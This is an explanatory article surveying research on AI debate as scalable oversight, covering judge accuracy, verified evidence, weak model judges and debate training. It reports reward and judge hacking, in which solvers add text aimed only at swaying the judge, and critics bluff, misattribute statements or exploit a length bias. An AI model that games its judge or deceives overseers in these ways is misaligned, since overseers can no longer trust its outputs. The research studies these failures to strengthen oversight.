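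Each conversation had only one persuader, so the experiments weren't debates, and the policy proposals had no agreed right answer. If two equally skilled AI debaters had the same word limit, neither would have an advantage in volume. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A dishonest debater may therefore still have an advantage over an equally skilled opponent with the same word limit, if inventing claims is easier than finding true ones.

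The outcome then depends heavily on how much space a rebuttal takes. Suppose each debater can make 12 statements, and the judge counts the claims that nobody has refuted. Bob makes 12 false claims, while Alice makes six true ones and uses her other six statements for rebuttals. If each rebuttal takes one statement, they tie at six claims each. If each takes two, Bob wins by nine to six. Alice would do better to make 12 claims of her own, but then neither debater would be checking the other. Under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, a single successful rebuttal can win Alice the debate.

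When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Debate training would normally use the verdict given straight after the arguments, when this influence is strongest. Nobody pointed out false claims to the participants during the conversation, so the experiments can't show how much influence a liar would lose if an opponent did.

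## Tying the verdict to evidence the judge can check

A debater gains from inventing claims only when the judge can't tell them from true ones. Some statements can carry a mark that the judge can trust whichever debater makes the statement. A computer can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in a document, rerun a program to see whether it gives the stated output, or check every step of a formal proof. An instrument can supply a measurement. Debaters can't fake evidence of these kinds, but they still choose which pieces to present.

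### How a mark changes the game

In the passport example, the truth affected the outcome only where it changed what debaters could show the judge. A mark makes what they can show depend on the truth. Alice can claim a six-week wait whatever the truth is, but she can show a verified notice of that wait only if the notice exists and she knows about it. The facts in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates carry such a mark because debaters can't lie about them.

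Each kind of mark covers only part of what a debater wants the judge to believe.

| Statement | What the check confirms | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | These words appear in this document | What they mean and whether they are true |
| Program output | This program gives this result on this input | Whether the program tests the right thing |
| Formal proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem expresses the original question |
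| Measurement | The instrument gave this reading | Whether it was working and what the reading implies |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proofs for doubly-efficient debate already allow for such checks, because the oracle can represent search results, camera or sensor readings, and the output of other software, as well as human judgment. The judge could therefore check a disputed step by experiment instead of asking a person.

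Tying the verdict to checkable evidence can bring the full computation closer to the truth. Suppose M, the instructions for the caffeine review, also includes running a program that recomputes each study's statistics from the raw data. This would expose the mistake every expert overlooked in 30 of the studies, so the answer the theorem counts as correct would no longer rely on those studies. But someone has to think of including that check in M.

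The judge can also settle a dispute by running a program, and if the program gives the same output every time, one run replaces collecting millions of human opinions. An experiment may be slow and expensive, but the judge has to run it only if Bob disputes what Alice says it would show. But debaters have to predict the oracle's answers as they prepare, and they may have no way to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

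### Short debates about long stories

Most experiments with checked evidence use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on which Guan and Hou later trained their models. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. They then gave 194 judges 90 seconds with the story, typically about 5,000 words long. Some judges also saw the extracts, and some saw both the extracts and the arguments. The table shows how often the judges were right, grouped by which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

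| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Story only | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Those with unlimited time | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The extracts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

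The writers in that study never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with only the story and the extracts, and 72.2 per cent of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant. The arguments again made no significant difference when the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure.

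In both studies, the debaters' own words added nothing to evidence that judges could check. But the judges could skim the story themselves, so they depended on the debaters less than they would on a much more capable AI.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read any of the story except through quotations. The debaters were people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software certified and highlighted in yellow. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. A consultant, who argued alone, had twice the space, so the judge could see as much quoted text per round as from two debaters.

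Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers added consultancy several months into the study, with a partly different group of people, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

An average debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the story in checked text and an average consultancy 5.8 per cent, so the amount judges saw can't explain the gap. Which parts they saw mattered more. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate has a reason to quote that evidence, but in 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

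Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in both roles and found no significant difference between debate (78 per cent) and consultancy (80 per cent). Having an opponent doesn't help much if the opponent can't find the right passage. In debates, GPT-4 produced only about a third as much new quoted text per round as people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted had already appeared.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

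Better AI debaters changed the result. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used software that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. Debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total. The table shows how often judges who couldn't see the story chose the right answer.

| What the judge had | People | Language model |
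|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

For comparison, people in an earlier study who could read the whole story were right 89 per cent of the time on similar questions.

Khan and colleagues then made their debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers. In one method, a model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

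The quotations probably explain part of this. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. Searching the story carefully helps a debater win, and it helps the honest side more if the story contains better evidence for the right answer.

Khan and colleagues let debaters only quote, only argue, or do both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so letting debaters explain their quotations helped the wrong side. Even with quotations alone, two opposed debaters still chose what the judge saw. The researchers say their results apply only when debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even when quotations were marked as verified or unverified,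 model judges sometimes believed the unverified ones after being told not to.

Letting the two sides reply to each other seems to matter less than letting the judge hear both. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared debate with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5 per cent of the time after debate, 82.2 per cent after hearing both consultants and 73.5 per cent after hearing only one. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7, 62.0 and 56.7 per cent. In both cases, most of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant remained when the two sides never answered each other. Judges were also about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

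### Tasks with nothing hidden

A judge who can't see the story can learn a lot from any genuine quotation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read and quote from an article the judge couldn't see. The other six had no hidden text and included mathematics, logic and college-level questions with pictures.

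Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone. When the article was hidden, judges did better with debate than alone, although judges who could read the article did at least as well without any debate. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a weaker judge slightly or not at all.

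This suggests that access to quotations produced much of the benefit in the earlier experiments. It doesn't prove it, because removing the article both leaves the judge with less to learn from the debaters and takes away the only statements that software could verify for the judge. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates.

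In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a different kind of advantage, a calculator that the judge didn't have, and tested them on 100 school mathematics problems. They also objected to measuring success by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who believes everything an honest AI says will usually be right, even though the AI would be rewarded just as much for lying.

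An alternative measure, the agent score difference, is how much more an AI earns by defending the true answer than the false one. Under the experiment's scoring rule, it equals twice the gap between the judge's confidence in the true answer after an AI defends it and the judge's confidence in the false answer after an AI defends that instead. If these are 80 and 60 per cent, the gap is only 20 points, so a liar does nearly as well as an honest AI. In the experiment, the average gap was 68 to 71 points for debate, 62 for a judge answering alone and 14 to 18 for consultancy. These averages combine debaters with and without the calculator, so they don't show whether the calculator helped. The judge had no calculator to check the debaters' sums.

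*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides better evidence about checking. The judge sees a programming problem or a coloured-grid puzzle, along with another model's complete answer. A critic then says whether the answer is right, and can support an objection with something the judge can work through, such as an input on which the program fails. The researchers tested five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one. They scored the judge using a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the answer. In the other two, it made no significant difference.

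The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer for itself. In the three pairs that improved, judges who heard a critic did so in at least 91 per cent of these verdicts. In the other two pairs, judges checked the answer in 61 to 82 per cent of verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 53 per cent with one. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so more checking might not have helped.

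Debate can therefore help without a hidden text, but a checkable objection helps little if the judge doesn't check it. Software could run the critic's failing input automatically, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest adding code execution, web search and formal verification to future experiments. A search engine alone may not be enough, since people in a study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers when they could look things up.

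### A wrong verdict from genuine quotations

One story in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues is about an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The question is what the ship's main concern is. Suppose Alice defends the correct answer, that it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and Bob says it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The quotations below come from the story, but the order and the numbers are invented.

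Bob quotes the ship as saying, "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition." He then quotes "like rabbits in a snare" and argues that anyone who traps people and wants them undamaged is probably a bounty hunter. Alice replies by quoting the ship's offer to go back to the Moon, which it makes after a passenger threatens to kill everyone. All three quotations pass the check. The judge starts at even odds and updates correctly on each one.

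| Quotation | If the masters are bounty hunters, it is | Confidence in Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers must not arrive damaged | Equally likely | 50% |
| "like rabbits in a snare" | Three times as likely | 75% |
| The ship offers to return to the Moon | Equally likely | 75% |

If the debate ends here, Bob wins. Both quotations are genuine, but Alice's fits both answers equally well. She needs to quote a line that would be surprising if Bob were right, such as the ship telling the passengers, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." If this line is 20 times less likely in a story about bounty hunters, the odds on Bob's answer fall from 3:1 to 3:20, a probability of about 13 per cent, and Alice wins.

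Alice could also point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This may be her most natural objection, but she can't prove it with a quotation, because no short extract shows what is missing from the rest of the story. She could prove it with a tool that searched the whole text for "bounty" and reported no matches. Similarly, the rules of the experiment with handwritten digits didn't let an honest debater reveal an empty pixel.

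### What checking leaves open

Selective quotation becomes a bigger problem as the body of evidence grows. Suppose one sentence in 200 seems to support the false answer when read on its own. A story of 400 sentences gives Bob two to quote, but a research literature of 40,000 sentences gives him 200. Alice may have thousands of better ones, but if each side can quote only ten, the judge sees ten from each. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw extracts without arguments became 2.8 points more likely to choose an answer for each additional extract supporting it. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would apply to debates that draw on published research.

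Checks can also test the wrong thing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debates on a set of programming problems exposed some tests that didn't match the instructions. A judge who relied on those tests could have rejected a program that did exactly what the problem asked. This is a good reason to let debaters dispute what a result means even when nobody disputes the result itself.

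Many questions have no decisive check. For example, no document or program can settle whether a training method will keep a future, more capable model honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters on unsettled scientific questions could propose real experiments for the judge to carry out. This might work for a few important decisions, but training needs a very large number of verdicts, and most couldn't be delayed a year for a result.

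A judge who assumes the worst about anything left out, like the one in Milgrom and Roberts's model, can still learn from a missing check. If Bob says the story names the bounty hunters but doesn't quote the passage, the passage probably doesn't exist. But if neither debater could have produced a check, the judge learns nothing from its absence. A debater with weak evidence therefore has a reason to move the argument towards claims that nobody can check.

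## Language models that stand in for the human judge

Someone has to rule on the claims that no document or program can settle, and training needs far more verdicts than people can give. The experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was fairly small, but it needed about 20,000. The researchers collected training data in two batches. For each batch, they ran two debates on each of 1,252 questions, and the debater they were training wrote two versions of every speech, so each debate produced four transcripts to judge. At ten minutes per verdict, one person working full time would need more than a year and a half to judge both batches.

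### Predictors and weaker models

A developer can collect human verdicts on a sample of debates and train a model to predict the verdicts on the rest, as Irving and colleagues envisioned. Alternatively, the developer can instruct an existing model that is weaker than the debaters to judge. Most experiments use the second approach because it requires no human verdicts.

A predictor estimates what a human judge would say, while an existing model used as the judge gives its own verdict. An experiment with an existing model therefore tests whether a weak judge can supervise a strong debater, but not whether a human judge can. The model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human judges, it agreed with those people on only about two-thirds of debates. Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs to models, and some of the models became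 more confident in those beliefs after debates that made people less confident in them.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and debaters in their 2026 training experiment are similar models with similar training, and that a person overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in other ways. They add that AI companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a weaker model is a realistic judge.

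### Where errors enter

When a language model predicts the human judge's verdict, debaters are rewarded according to that prediction, which stands in for a verdict that is itself a stand-in for the truth. The table shows what happens to a debater who argues for a false answer.

| The person would | The model predicts that the person would | Does the false answer earn the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | Reject it | No |
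| Accept it | Accept it | Yes, through the person's error |
| Reject it | Accept it | Yes, through the model's error |
| Accept it | Reject it | No, because the two errors cancel |

Suppose people are right in 90 per cent of debates between two answers, and a model predicts their verdicts correctly 95 per cent of the time. The model is right in 85 per cent of debates if all its misses fall on debates that people got right, and in 95 per cent if they all fall on debates that people got wrong. A model that predicted people's verdicts perfectly would be right in 90 per cent, because it would copy all their errors, including the systematic ones.

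These figures describe debates from before training. During training, debaters learn to use whatever arguments win. Suppose that out of every 100 false arguments a debater might try, one would persuade both the person and the model, three would persuade only the model, and the other 96 would fail. Training would then reward four false arguments, three of which a person would have rejected. The developer can fix this by collecting human verdicts on the new debates and retraining the model to predict them. Training would still reward the false argument that persuades people, so better prediction makes the system's remaining errors more like the human judge's.

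When an existing model is the judge, the only link is from the truth to that model's verdict. Training still rewards debaters for winning through the model's errors, but collecting human verdicts wouldn't show which of those errors a person would also make.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

The 2024 experiment with 10,000 verdicts per batch used a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to predict human judges' verdicts and stated confidence, not the correct answers. The training data were 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. The researchers say that roughly 10 per cent of the human verdicts may have been wrong.

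The judge was trained for two reasons. The original GPT-4-Turbo sided with a consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants were defending the right answer only half the time. It was also overconfident in the probabilities it stated, which matters when the probability is the reward. After training, the judge was more accurate and its probabilities were closer to how often it was right.

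The debaters were copies of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, first trained to imitate transcripts of people and GPT-4 models debating. Then, for each pair of alternative speeches, the researchers adjusted the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. Over the course of training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Anthropic had trained Claude for one-turn debates in 2023 without a significant gain in judge accuracy. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debate and 68 per cent after hearing a single consultant. More persuasive consultants did not make the judge more accurate.

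The trained debaters also quoted the story differently from the trained consultants. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from it than at the start. Consultants quoted about 70 per cent fewer, although that figure is very uncertain, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in a second speech had already appeared in the first.

To see whether the models had learned to exploit this particular judge, the researchers had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, score the same models. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. This is good evidence that debate training did little to exploit the first judge's quirks, whereas the consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. The two judges may still share errors that this comparison can't detect, since OpenAI built both and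 neither is a person. The researchers also assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend the wrong answer. The experiment therefore measured how accurately the judge ruled, but did not test whether a system free to choose its answer would learn to give the true one.

### A stronger model and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, August 2026) lets the system choose its own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to score well without doing the task, and judge hacking is one form of it.

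A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice, who solves competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train during the experiment. It rules only on Alice's final answer. On its own, the judge solves about 67 per cent of the problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

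The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge sees only Alice's solution, and with training on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. They measured this accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
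| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic raised peak accuracy by about 2.1 points. Training on correct answers would have raised it by about 4.7 points, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak accuracy is the higher one at 99.9 per cent. They admit that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also rests on only three training runs without a critic and four with one. They consider it more important that accuracy without a critic fell after its peak as training continued, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. A developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training there.

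### Measuring how reliable the judge is

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which combines four counts:

- TP, correct solutions that the judge accepts
- TN, wrong solutions that the judge rejects
- FP, wrong solutions that the judge accepts
- FN, correct solutions that the judge rejects

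MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The result is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The invented example below shows why this measure is more useful than the share of correct verdicts. In both columns, Alice wrote 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
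|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 87% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Once hacked, the judge accepts nearly every solution, but it is still right 72 per cent of the time because most of the solutions are correct. The MCC shows that its verdicts now barely distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The MCC detects the opposite failure equally well, when a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything.

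Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. Her solutions began to include text unrelated to the mathematics that served only to influence the judge. One such tactic appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and these tactics did not dominate her solutions, although Alice still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

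An extra experiment suggests why a model learns to hack so easily. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think this is because mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, whereas a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem. A system might then learn an exploit from a few problems and use it on all the others, including those the judge would otherwise have got right.

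### What the reward does to instructions

Bob's standard prompt told him to be an honest broker and to confirm Alice's solution if it was correct. He often confirmed her solutions early in training but rarely did by the end, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected them. A second prompt that simply told him to argue against Alice led to the same behaviour. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning and also quibbled about the problem's wording, though the quibbles rarely won him a majority of the judge's votes.

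In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but after training with the reward she ignored the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary training. This is encouraging, because the verdicts pushed her towards correct answers even from a bad start. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, a prompt is a mild test. A model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

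They also checked whether the contest had settled by pitting earlier and later versions of the two players against each other. Alice seems to have stopped improving after about 40 per cent of training and Bob after about 25 per cent. They found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. But a contest can also settle because both players have stopped finding new arguments, and an exploration guarantee would have to rule this out.

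### Limits on the critic

These results depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. In preliminary experiments with no limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

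A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge who couldn't have found it, and explaining such errors is the main reason for having a critic. The right limit may also be hard to set without correct answers. Something is clearly wrong if the critic wins every debate, but if it wins 40 per cent of debates when it should win 25 per cent, the problem can be detected only by checking the results against the correct answers.

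Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another training experiment from 2026, in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The critic's objections became harsh and unfounded, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models than the other experiment, and adjusted all of the model's parameters. The model in the other experiment could mostly solve its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), to leave it something to learn. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The reward rule can't explain the difference in results by itself, since both critics spoke last and gained from every rejection. The word limit is a plausible explanation, because the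 critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also came to dominate when it had no limit. If that is right, both results indicate that a critic will exploit a weak judge if the rules let it.

The solver could improve while the judge got worse because, as the debate-training research group Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. If a judge accepts 12 per cent of correct solutions and 4 per cent of wrong ones, it wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Training can use that difference. If the critic becomes equally good at getting both kinds rejected, the difference disappears and training no longer favours correct solutions.

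### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weakened version of their judge, which could not reason before answering and had to respond in under 50 words. It was unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players said. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the hacking, and a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob, slowed it further. With all three turns, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with the normal judge and a single critique.

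The arguments were not honest. Bob mostly bluffed, for example by attributing things to Alice that she hadn't written, and Alice replied with emphatic language and accusations. Kenton and colleagues call the better verdicts a tentative sign that extra turns help, but say this behaviour is not what they had hoped for. Irving and colleagues hoped both debaters would become honest, but here only the solver's answers improved.

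In a further experiment, the researchers froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the correct answers to reward honesty. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether Alice's answer was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that its initial judgment may have been too hard to change. Either problem would threaten completeness, because a model that can tell which answer is right may still fail to get the judge to accept it.

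### Whether the critic needs training

Training two players together is slow and difficult, and using a fixed critic would be much simpler. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate (how far each update changes the model) to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then asked a weaker model, acting as judge, how likely each solution was to be correct. They imitated training by selecting solutions that the judge rated highly. For example, taking the highest-rated of ten random solutions imitates mild training to get high ratings from the judge. This method picks the highest-rated of all 50 solutions about 18 per cent of the time, compared with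 2 per cent for a random pick. The researchers could also apply the same selection to the critiques, so they could strengthen one player without the other.

The study used 28 questions covering programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. With no critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval, so judge hacking appeared after very little optimisation. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of question. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

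This suggests that an untrained critic is enough, but in preliminary experiments Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic at all, and they concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The results may differ because of how strongly each experiment optimised the solver. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already produces, while reinforcement learning can gradually find ones it would almost never have written, including ones that a fixed critic can't answer. Arcadia Alignment names weak optimisation as a possible reason for its result, and says that selecting solutions question by question can't reveal an exploit that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found signs of such exploits, so their result is probably the better guide to training, even though they report it only briefly.

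*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) also used untrained players. A critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. The researchers argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This is true of occasional mistakes, but a judge who systematically rejects correct answers would teach the model to avoid them.

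A single critique gave nearly all the benefit there, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues did see a benefit from a third turn, but the results don't conflict, because their judge was much weaker and their players had learned to exploit it.

It is less clear how capable a judge has to be. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of capability, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research to which they later added mathematics problems. The threshold can't simply be the share of tasks that the judge can solve alone, because a judge that solved 12.5 per cent of the puzzles benefited from a critic, while one that solved 59 per cent of the programming problems did not. The May paper suggests that the benefit depends instead on whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether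 the judge checks the critic's objections, but with only five pairs of models, these factors are hard to separate from general ability.

### Letting the models agree

Another way to deal with a weak judge that is easy to exploit is to give it less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with two models that disagree about an expert-level question. The models look for the specific point on which their disagreement depends, rather than defending fixed answers, and either may adopt the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or reach a fixed number of turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer. That judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate.

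The method succeeds largely because it leaves the judge fewer decisions than a debate with fixed sides, in which the judge has to decide every case. Suppose the two models agree on the right answer in 50 per cent of cases and on a wrong one in 20 per cent. They disagree in the other 30 per cent, and the judge picks correctly in half of those. If the judge accepts every answer the models agree on, the final answer is right in 65 per cent of cases, and only 15 of those 65 points depend on the judge's ability.

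Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that their method and debate are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. They also didn't train the models on the judge's verdicts. Under such training, two models that share a reward could both earn it by agreeing on whatever false answer the judge is most likely to accept, and neither would gain by objecting. The result is a good reason to let honest models cooperate, but it doesn't show how to make a model honest when its reward comes from a fallible judge, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

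### Questions without known answers

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not have measured the results otherwise. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to questions without known answers. They warn that without an objective standard, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that merely sounds plausible. Errors in the tasks they have in mind, such as open-ended research or summarising long documents, are rarely as clear-cut as a wrong step in a calculation.

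Judges trained on human verdicts are almost as rare. The 2024 experiment used one trained on about 1,600 human verdicts, but its questions tested reading comprehension and its debaters were assigned sides. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues and Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate both used existing models as judges. Nobody has combined a predictor of human verdicts with debaters that choose their own answers and are trained hard enough to find the predictor's weaknesses.

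Language models also gave the verdicts on the fully trained debaters in the 2024 experiment and in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. A simple next step would be to show people a sample of those debates. With 400 debates, a developer could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the model's verdicts differ from human ones. At ten minutes per debate, the judging would take about 67 hours. The sample would reveal exploits that work only on the model. To find exploits that also work on people, the developer would need judges who know more than those people.

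## Knowledge that the judge cannot understand

On some questions, no better-informed judge exists. Both debaters may know the true answer but be unable to write down any series of steps that would lead a person to accept it. This differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the debaters themselves can't find the flaw in an argument.

### A language without a dictionary

In reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes raised Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate without seeing any translations. Suppose there is a lot of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no bilingual speakers and no document in both languages. A model that learns to predict both kinds of text becomes fluent in each. It has probably learned enough to translate a Klingon sentence into English, but nobody can tell whether the translation is correct.

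Learning to translate this way is possible in practice. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned to translate without any parallel texts. With human languages, a bilingual speaker can check the results.

Suppose Alice says that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and Bob says it means "minor success". The word appears 1,000 times in what the debaters have read, and Alice's meaning fits slightly better in 540 places and Bob's in 460. If each use shifts the odds by a factor of 1.1 and the uses are independent, Alice's 80 extra uses give odds of about 2,000 to 1 in her favor. But if each debater can quote only ten uses, each quotes ten that favor their own meaning, so the quotations cancel out and the judge ends at even odds.

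Alice could instead state the totals and let Bob dispute any single use. The judge would then have to decide which meaning fits a particular sentence, which requires knowing the other words in it. Bob can dispute those words in the same way, so the question is no simpler. Alice also may not know the totals. People can learn Spanish words without remembering every sentence they learned them from, and so can a model.

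### Intuitions without a record

The same difficulty can arise in ordinary subjects. A model trained on a million software projects might predict that a new program will be hard to maintain. Its only reason may be that the program fits a complicated pattern that predicted trouble in the past, and the model may be unable to put that pattern into words. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that debate works badly for this kind of knowledge, or is at least extremely inefficient at extracting it.

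In principle, the debaters could argue about the pattern's record by repeatedly splitting the data in half, as in the prime-counting debate. But Barnes thought it unreasonable to expect debaters to know how well the pattern did on each part of the data. Training strengthens a pattern because it works, but doesn't keep a list of the cases where it worked.

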